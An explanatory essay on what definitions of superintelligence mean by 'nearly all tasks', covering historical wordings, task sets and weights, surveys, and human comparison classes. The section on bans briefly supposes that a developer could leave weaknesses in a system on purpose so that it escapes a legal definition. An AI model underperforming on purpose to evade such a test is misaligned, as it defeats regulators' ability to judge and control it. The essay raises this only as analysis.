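# What "better than humans at nearly all tasks" means: the scope and limits of superintelligence

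## What is superintelligence, and why do its definitions say "nearly all"?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of mental work. Most people who use the word today mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a computer system or a large group of them, although an enhanced human brain would also fit some older definitions. The idea dates from the 1960s and has since moved from speculative papers into company strategy, petitions and draft legislation, where the exact wording of its definition matters more.

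Common definitions of superintelligence specify a set of tasks or fields, a group of humans for comparison, and a margin by which the machine must outperform them. Most also qualify "all" with a word such as "virtually", "practically" or "essentially". These definitions describe how well a system performs. Whether anyone would give it a particular task and whether some things would remain beyond it are separate questions.

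### Sixty years of wording

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the earliest of the standard definitions, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces this idea from Good to later writers. Good welcomed the prospect and opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

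This definition has no hedge, and the argument depends on that. If the machine is better than humans at *all* intellectual activities, it follows that it is better at designing machines. With "nearly all", the argument needs the further premise that machine design is not among the exceptions, which may well be true but requires evidence.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so skill at calculation and logic would not be enough. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network or laboratory-grown brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not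 intellects and because, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Even with the hedge "practically every", the standard is demanding, and a system with many superhuman achievements would not meet it if it also had many failures.

Bostrom's best-known wording comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes at length. It "tentatively" defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Cognitive performance" replaces "smarter", which shifts the focus from a quality of the mind to results that an observer could measure. "Of interest" is a second hedge, since somebody has to decide which domains are interesting. In a critical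 lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) quoted another version from the book, about outperforming "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version requires superiority in "many" domains rather than "virtually all", but sets a higher standard by comparing the intellect with the best current human minds rather than with humans in general. Wilks noted that Bostrom conceded the vagueness.

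The most widely circulated description of superintelligence comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

| Wording | Margin | How many | Of what | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | far surpass | all | intellectual activities | any man, however clever |
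| Bostrom, 1998 | much smarter | practically every | field | the best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly exceeds | virtually all | domains of interest | humans |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | significantly outperform | essentially all | cognitive tasks | all humans |

Whether a definition says "domains" or "tasks" can change whether a particular system counts as superintelligent. Medicine is a domain, and reading one kind of scan is a task within it. An AI could be far better than doctors at medicine as a whole but worse at a few medical tasks, which would count as exceptions only under a definition that says "tasks". The words "cognitive" and "intellectual" also narrow a definition, by limiting it to what can be done by thinking and communicating, without a body. Under these wordings, being unable to carry a sofa upstairs doesn't count against an AI.

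The human standard is ambiguous too. Good's "any man" compares the machine with people one at a time. "All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together, and a system might beat every living physicist individually yet still achieve less than physics as a profession. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT researcher Max Tegmark said that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". This implies that surpassing humanity collectively is enough to qualify as superintelligence, but not that it is required. Bostrom's plain "humans" of 2014 could refer to a typical person, though the other wordings suggest that he had the best in mind.

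### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, which is why, as Wilks pointed out, a definition of superintelligence has to mention many domains. A chess engine can defeat any grandmaster but can do nothing else. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is more useful but also narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts, explicitly excludes AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to *AI as IA*, Bostrom did allow for "domain-specific" superintelligences, but that qualifier is essential because the term would otherwise cover a pocket calculator.

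Artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from these programs in breadth. Here it means an AI roughly as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. It need not be outstanding at any of them. Superintelligence requires both the breadth of AGI and a margin over humans like the one chess engines have over chess players. This distinction is easy to miss in public debate. The Future of Life Institute's press release for its statement (Hardin, 2026) includes a forecast that frontier systems could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. That would be near AGI or a little past it, well short of "all humans" and "essentially all" tasks.

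Specialists do not always distinguish these terms either. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes the literature for using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and proposes reserving "ultraintelligence" for a system that can also improve its own architecture. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats Good's term "ultraintelligence" as an older name for superintelligence. Arbital's reading fits Good's text better, because Good derived the ability to design better machines from his definition rather than making it a separate condition.

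### Three ways of being super

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined work far outstrips that of any existing mind or organisation.
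- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

What "outperform" means depends on the form of superintelligence. A mind that thinks like a competent human but a thousand times faster can do about nineteen years of thinking in a week. With no deadline, though, its answers might be no better than a competent person's. Whether it outperforms humans at a task therefore depends on whether the test measures or limits time.

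A collective gains most on work that divides into parts, and less on other work. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Counting collectives as a form of superintelligence is a change from 1998, when Bostrom denied that companies and the scientific community could qualify. Today's organisations still would not, but a large and well-organised enough system of lesser minds could.

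Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to measure by counting tasks. According to the guide, such a system need not be better or faster than humans at the things they already do. Its advantage could lie in work that no human has ever been able to do, and which therefore appears on no list of human tasks. *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a stricter definition that requires the system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Even so, a test based only on existing human occupations could miss much of what made the system important.

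Bostrom argued that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can already do well, but share the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually develop the others. If so, a gap in a superintelligence's abilities may be temporary. This again depends on the superintelligence being able to build better AI.

### Why the definitions hedge

Some tasks have a maximum level of performance that humans can reach. An attentive child can learn to play tic-tac-toe without mistakes, and a player who makes no mistakes cannot lose, so no intelligence can beat that child within the rules. Arbital accounts for this by sorting performance into five grades: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. It defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman *or* optimal in every cognitive domain, which keeps "all" and relaxes "better" instead. Arbital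 adds that a superintelligence that strongly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent. The limit on performance therefore depends on how the task is described, and a more broadly described task may have a much higher limit, or no apparent limit.

Other tasks require a human, or even a particular person. An AI might write a better apology than the person who did the harm, but the injured party wanted that person to apologise. An AI might also weigh evidence better than jurors do, but it cannot meet a court's requirement for a jury of citizens. The AI lacks standing in these cases, and more intelligence would not provide it. Arbital's device does not help here because what the AI does would not count as performing the task, so it is neither superhuman nor optimal.

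Definitions also say "nearly" because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about "all" tasks. Suppose a system transformed every science and ran companies better than any executive, but lost to a few enthusiasts at an obscure parlour game. Without "nearly", the definition would exclude this system, even though the loss would not change anyone's hopes or fears about it. "Nearly" allows for such trivial exceptions, but none of the definitions specifies how many exceptions are too many, or whether an important exception counts for more than a trivial one.

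How many exceptions "nearly all" has to allow for depends on whether intelligence is one ability or many. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension, on which any two agents can be ranked, without discussing the matter at length. If intelligence were a single dimension, exceptions would be rare, because a system far above humans on it would be better at almost everything that draws on intelligence. But if intelligence is a bundle of partly independent abilities, a system could be far ahead of humans on most of them and behind on several that matter. AlphaFold and the chess engines show that abilities can be this uneven in narrow systems, but not how uneven they would be in a general one.

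### What the hedge does to arguments about danger and bans

Arguments that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe rarely require the machine to be better than humans at everything, only at particular tasks, such as designing AI, breaking into computers or persuading people. They also require, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes, that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it. Because the definitions say "nearly all", the danger depends partly on which tasks are the exceptions. An AI's failure at some task does not show that it is harmless, because that task may have no bearing on the danger, and the label "superintelligent" alone does not show that an AI has a particular dangerous ability.

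Defining superintelligence is a practical problem for a ban. More than 71,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" appears in the context paragraph above the call, but the call itself does not define the term. A petition can work without a definition, but a statute or treaty would need a test that an inspector could apply before the system existed, when there was nothing yet to measure. A developer might also argue that a system was exempt because it still lagged behind people at some tasks, and could even leave a few weaknesses in place for that purpose.

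One way around this is to regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill identifies precursors to superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. This approach focuses on the one activity that Good singled out in 1965 and makes a complete list of tasks less important.

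### "Super Intelligence" in US government usage

The word has had a second, official meaning in the United States since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". As Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties. For now, the new term has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This definition does not require any comparison with human ability, so it includes programs that recommend films.

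The definition may change. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. Only Congress can enact one, and Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could alter which products fall under existing AI laws. The order's present definition could also complicate a ban, because a law against developing "Super Intelligence" that borrowed it would prohibit nearly all AI.

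Not everyone has adopted the new usage. In TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé expected the clash with Bostrom's established meaning to hold it back. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" on pages of the State and Energy Departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that meet, or nearly meet, the older, stricter definition. For now, spelling can help readers tell the two meanings apart. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words.

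## Which tasks are counted, and how much does each one weigh?

"Nearly all" describes a share of tasks, and to calculate it, someone has to decide which tasks to count and how much weight to give each one. The standard definitions of superintelligence don't specify either. Applying one of them therefore requires choosing a *task set*, which is a collection of tasks with a weight for each.

The choice of weights can change whether an AI counts as better than humans at "nearly all" tasks, even when its abilities stay the same. Suppose an AI is better than people at 95 of 100 tasks, and the other five account for 30% of all wages. If every task counts equally, the AI is ahead on 95% of them, which most people would call "nearly all". If tasks are weighted by wages, it is ahead on 70%, which few would. If the five tasks accounted for only 1% of wages, the wage-weighted figure would be 99%.

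Giving each task the same weight leaves the choice of weights to whoever wrote the list. A list with fifty entries for programming and one for nursing gives programming fifty times the weight of nursing. Weights are needed only because the definition is "nearly all" tasks rather than "all" tasks, since a system that is better at every task comes out ahead under any weighting.

### Every task a computer could set

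Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI theorists who now both work at Google DeepMind, proposed the broadest task set in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. It can stand for a program or for a person pressing buttons.
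- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the task.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, including ones with an element of chance, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
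- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game with two coins. Each round, the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Because V counts rewards from every round, agents gain by learning quickly as well as by starting out skilled.

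Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weights can't all be equal, because the set of environments is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that makes the simple guess will do better on average.

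The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. An elaborate world that gave the full reward whatever the agent did would be complex but very easy.

This score is rightly low for narrow systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would collect a high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would outscore Deep Blue.

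The score has serious problems as a guide to "nearly all tasks", though, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out two of them. First, the score depends on the reference computer. K is in an exponent, so a shift of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. This matters even if, as Legg and Hutter argued, switching computers changes K by at most a constant that is small for any reasonable choice. Second, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which is too little to describe a hospital ward or a courtroom on an ordinary reference computer, so a system could in principle fail at every human job and lose almost none of its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either,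 because no program can compute K for every environment.

### Tasks of human interest

Legg and Hutter also wrote *From AGI to ASI*, with twelve others, which uses their score only as theoretical background. Its working definition requires superhuman ability across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, the paper suggests keeping only those of "current and future human interest" or giving the others less weight. It warns that dropping the others would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that hold for the full set.

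This task set is much closer to what most people have in mind. It includes unpaid activities such as raising children and arguing about politics. It also includes things people want to do but cannot yet, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, which a list of existing jobs would omit. These unachieved tasks matter most for the "quality" form of superintelligence, whose advantage may lie in work no human has managed.

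Nobody can list all the tasks that count, because people's interests differ and future interests are unknown. In 1900, for example, nobody cared about debugging software. The phrase also gives the tasks no weights. Two people who disagree about how much poetry matters compared with logistics could therefore disagree about whether the same system is superintelligent, without either being mistaken.

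### Paid work

When the tasks counted are economic, wages or prices provide ready-made weights. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote the best-known example, OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much weaker than "nearly all", since taken literally it requires only a little over half. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours worked or money earned. Goldfeder and colleagues add that any test of this definition would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

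Researchers who need a list often use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, defined "almost all" economically relevant tasks as more than 90% of those in O*NET. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also uses 90%, but its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform strong professionals on at least that share of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation.

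A system could meet one of these 90% thresholds and miss the other. Under the 2019 wording, the remaining tenth of tasks could include everything that surgeons, electricians and judges do. The 2026 wording rules this out for office professions, because the system has to reach 90% in each one separately, but it exempts physical work altogether. Neither wording weights tasks by wages, so a system would still qualify if the 10% of a lawyer's tasks it couldn't do were the ones clients paid most for.

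Studies of what AI can already do often use a narrower list of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 tasks based on O*NET. On text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

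That forecast is close to "nearly all", but only of the text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt. This selection excludes much of what is hard for AI. The standard for success is also "minimally sufficient quality", which is well below outperforming people.

### Mental abilities

Psychologists divide up what people can do by ability instead of by job. They look for the underlying abilities that explain why people who do well on one test also tend to do well on certain others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of this kind of statistical work, and tests for AGI with tasks adapted from those used on people.

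Their score has ten components, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. The weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that requires a score of 100%, but they matter a lot if the bar is lower. If "nearly all" meant 90%, a system that could not store any new long-term memories would pass, even though a person with the same impairment could not hold most jobs.

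Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to prevent this by combining scores with a weighted *geometric mean*, which multiplies them instead of adding them. The index also has ten components, including physical embodiment and economic output. Suppose a system has a perfect score on nine equally weighted components and a score of 0.1 on the tenth. An ordinary average would give it 0.91, and the geometric mean gives 0.79. If any component scores zero, the geometric mean is zero. How far strengths should make up for weaknesses is therefore a separate choice from the weights, and "nearly all" doesn't specify either one.

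A task set built from abilities also has gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and describe their standard as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". They use "Replacement AI" for a standard that also covers physical work. Another gap arises because the statistical method behind the theory detects abilities on which people differ. It would miss a skill that everyone had to the same degree, even if an AI struggled with it.

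### From single tasks to whole projects

Most jobs combine many tasks, so a small share of failures can add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI can do 95 of 100 tasks and cannot do the other five at all. If a project needs 20 tasks, each picked independently at random from the list, the chance that the AI can do all of them is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. If it could do 99 of the 100 tasks, it could complete about 82% of projects alone. The four additional tasks more than double the number of projects that need no human, so the difference between "nearly all" and "all" can matter a lot in practice.

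The calculation assumes that tasks occur independently, but in real work they do not. Suppose the 100 tasks are divided among five equally common kinds of project, each requiring 20 of them. If the AI's five failures all fall within one kind of project, it can complete the other four kinds, or 80% of all projects, but if each kind contains one failure, it cannot complete any. The AI scores 95 out of 100 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires knowing which tasks occur together, and a list of tasks does not include that.

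The example also exaggerates how much these gaps matter. An AI that is worse than a human at a task can often still do it well enough, or reach the goal another way. When it does need help, it may not need much, since the average project in the 36% case contains only one task that the AI cannot do.

"95 of 100" is ambiguous. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, discussed the same problem in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. In the first case an employer can give the tasks it fails to people, but in the second somebody has to check everything. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguish between the two.

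### Every task or every occupation: a survey of AI researchers

If occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. AI researchers' forecasts in a long-running survey do not follow this reasoning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's 2023 wave, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

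Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached a 50% probability. The resulting dates differ from the median of the individual answers.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first wave, which had 352 respondents and already showed a gap between the two wordings. A post on the forum LessWrong, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, compares the dates from the first three waves. The fourth wave took place in December 2024, but its results did not appear until September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

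| Wave | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has shrunk since 2022 but has never been less than half a century. The LessWrong post explains that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be very general, so that an occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines would master every occupation no later than they mastered every task, but the forecasts put occupations later.

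Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

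Respondents may also have been forecasting when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. A specialist review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), misreads the question in this way when it describes the occupations forecast as requiring "economic deployment", so hurried respondents could have misread it too.

Careless drafting is a less likely explanation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that the team tested questions by having people think aloud while answering, and kept the wording almost identical from wave to wave. Answers are sensitive to framing in other ways too. In 2023, the midpoint was 34 years away when respondents estimated the probability of machines mastering every task by given years, but 17 years away when they estimated the years for given probabilities.

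When the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts in April and May 2026, their median date for AGI, as the institute defines it, was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is later than the earlier survey's date of 2042 for every task, even though the institute's definition requires only 90% of non-physical tasks and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. The comparison is loose, because the experts were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could take longer than building it.

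None of these dates is a reliable guide to what AI can do now. In 2023 the survey's midpoint for AI solving long-standing open problems in mathematics was 27 years away. By late 2026, as *From AGI to ASI* notes, AI systems had produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Portfolio adds that the survey, by its own account, probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The survey is still useful as evidence of how much wording matters, since changing one noun moved the forecast by more than fifty years.

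### Does important work fall outside the list?

Narayanan's keynote raises a deeper objection to task lists, that much human work lies outside the tasks someone can specify. Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers: *deciding* what to build, by understanding customers and planning; *executing* the plan, by writing and debugging code; and *delivering* the software, by testing it, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is shrinking the middle layer, but that was only about a third of the work to begin with, and the other two layers may be growing. An AI could therefore be superhuman at every coding task on a list while most of a software engineer's job remained.

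The tasks that are easiest to list may also be the ones that suit AI best. Narayanan argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and these also make the most convenient test questions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from across the US economy. Hundreds of experts helped build it, yet Epoch AI considers using complex benchmarks to predict job automation "fundamentally flawed" and compares it to searching under a streetlight.

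One reply is that deciding and delivering are tasks too. A list could include "find out what this customer needs and supply it", just as Grace meant "task" to include entire occupations. That task would be hard to score, but the difficulty would not show that people do it better. Narayanan's evidence that AI is not affecting these layers comes from the systems available so far, and the keynote presents its explanation of why AI lags in creativity as hypotheses that still need testing. Accountability for the result, which is part of the delivery layer, may depend on who does the work rather than how well it is done, in which case AI could not provide it just by becoming more capable.

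The objection is therefore strong against lists of small, checkable steps but weaker against the idea of a task set. Still, a task set with entries as large as "run this hospital for a year" is harder to use, because it has fewer entries, each carries a lot of weight, and testing even one is slow and expensive.

### Is speed of learning a better measure?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would abandon checklists. They argue that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one by one would never end. They propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can *learn* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills.

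Goldfeder and colleagues argue in part that people greatly overestimate how general they are. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs play far better. Humans evolved to be good at a limited range of things and cannot easily see beyond it. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that because resources are finite, a system that concentrates on protein folding should be better at it than one that also has to fold laundry.

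Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because the first assumes unlimited resources. The limited case is more relevant to a definition of superintelligence, because any real AI will have limits too.

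Learning speed adds information that a list of current abilities lacks. If an AI is worse than people at five tasks today, that hardly matters if it could master each of them in an afternoon, but it matters a great deal if it would need ten years of practice. This idea departs less from earlier work than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest, however. They fault Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability, but an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework starts without knowing which environment it is in and loses reward until it finds out.

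Learning speed can't replace the list either, because it has to be measured on particular tasks. One system might pick up new programming languages in minutes but need months to learn how to calm a frightened child, while another might do the reverse. To say which learns faster overall, someone would have to choose the test tasks and decide how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues face this problem in their definition, which includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility". They don't define that word, but mention economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings. The first would bring back wages and prices as weights, and the second would require people to agree on which tasks matter.

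## Better than which humans, by how much and at what cost?

Even with an agreed set of tasks, "better than humans" requires choosing a *comparison class*, the humans whose performance an AI must beat. The usual candidates, from easiest to hardest to beat, are a typical person, an expert at the task, the best individual in the world, a large organisation, and all of humanity working together.

The gaps in ability between a typical person, a professional, the best individual and a large organisation depend on the task. A typical person can't translate a Japanese contract into English, while a professional translator does it well, and a thousand translators working together would hardly improve on what the best of them could write alone. But no engineer could design an airliner alone in a lifetime, so for that task beating the best individual means little, and the only serious comparison is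 with an organisation.

Even "the best individual" is ambiguous. The winner of a decathlon outscores every other athlete overall but would lose most of the ten events to specialists. Similarly, an AI could beat every living person on average across all tasks without beating the top specialist at any of them. Under Bostrom's 1998 wording, a superintelligence must meet the harder standard of beating the best human brains in practically every field.

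### Percentiles and where they run out

For the lower rungs, researchers usually rank an AI within a group of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting what share of them a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. This suits abilities that everyone uses, such as memory and attention, but not specialised skills. If one adult in a thousand can read Sanskrit, a program that has learned only the alphabet beats about 99.9% of adults.

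Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, avoid this problem by counting only people who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate adults and ignore everyone else. Their scheme has five levels of AI performance:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems they place there |
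|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

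A *general* system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues define superintelligence as a general system at level 5. They decline to set the exact share of tasks required, but expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

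A system only slightly better than every human would qualify for Level 5, whereas Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute all require a large or significant lead. Percentiles can't express such a lead because they stop at 100. They are also hard to use near the top. Nobody knows who the world's best midwife is, for example, because midwives aren't ranked the way chess players are. Burnell and colleagues note that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that it is difficult to say how uncertain a sample's maximum is.

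Arbital's five grades take into account how far a system's performance is from that of humans. They include subhuman, for a system that does worse than most people, and par-human, for one that does about as well as most, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system usually beats every human and always beats most of them, while a strongly superhuman one is better than all humans by a significant margin. A chess program that usually beats the world champion but sometimes loses is weakly superhuman. Today's Stockfish is strongly superhuman, and is far stronger than Deep Blue according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026).

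The fifth grade, optimal, does not refer to humans. It covers games such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where even a superintelligence can only draw against a careful child, however many games they play.

### Counting people and years

Definitions that go beyond the best individual specify a number of people and an amount of time. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to diagnose patients and sit exams, and a one-month AGI would have to found companies and make scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would have to do "basically everything", because Ngo thinks longer projects can almost always be split into parts. Ngo also accounts for group size,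 defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together for a year.

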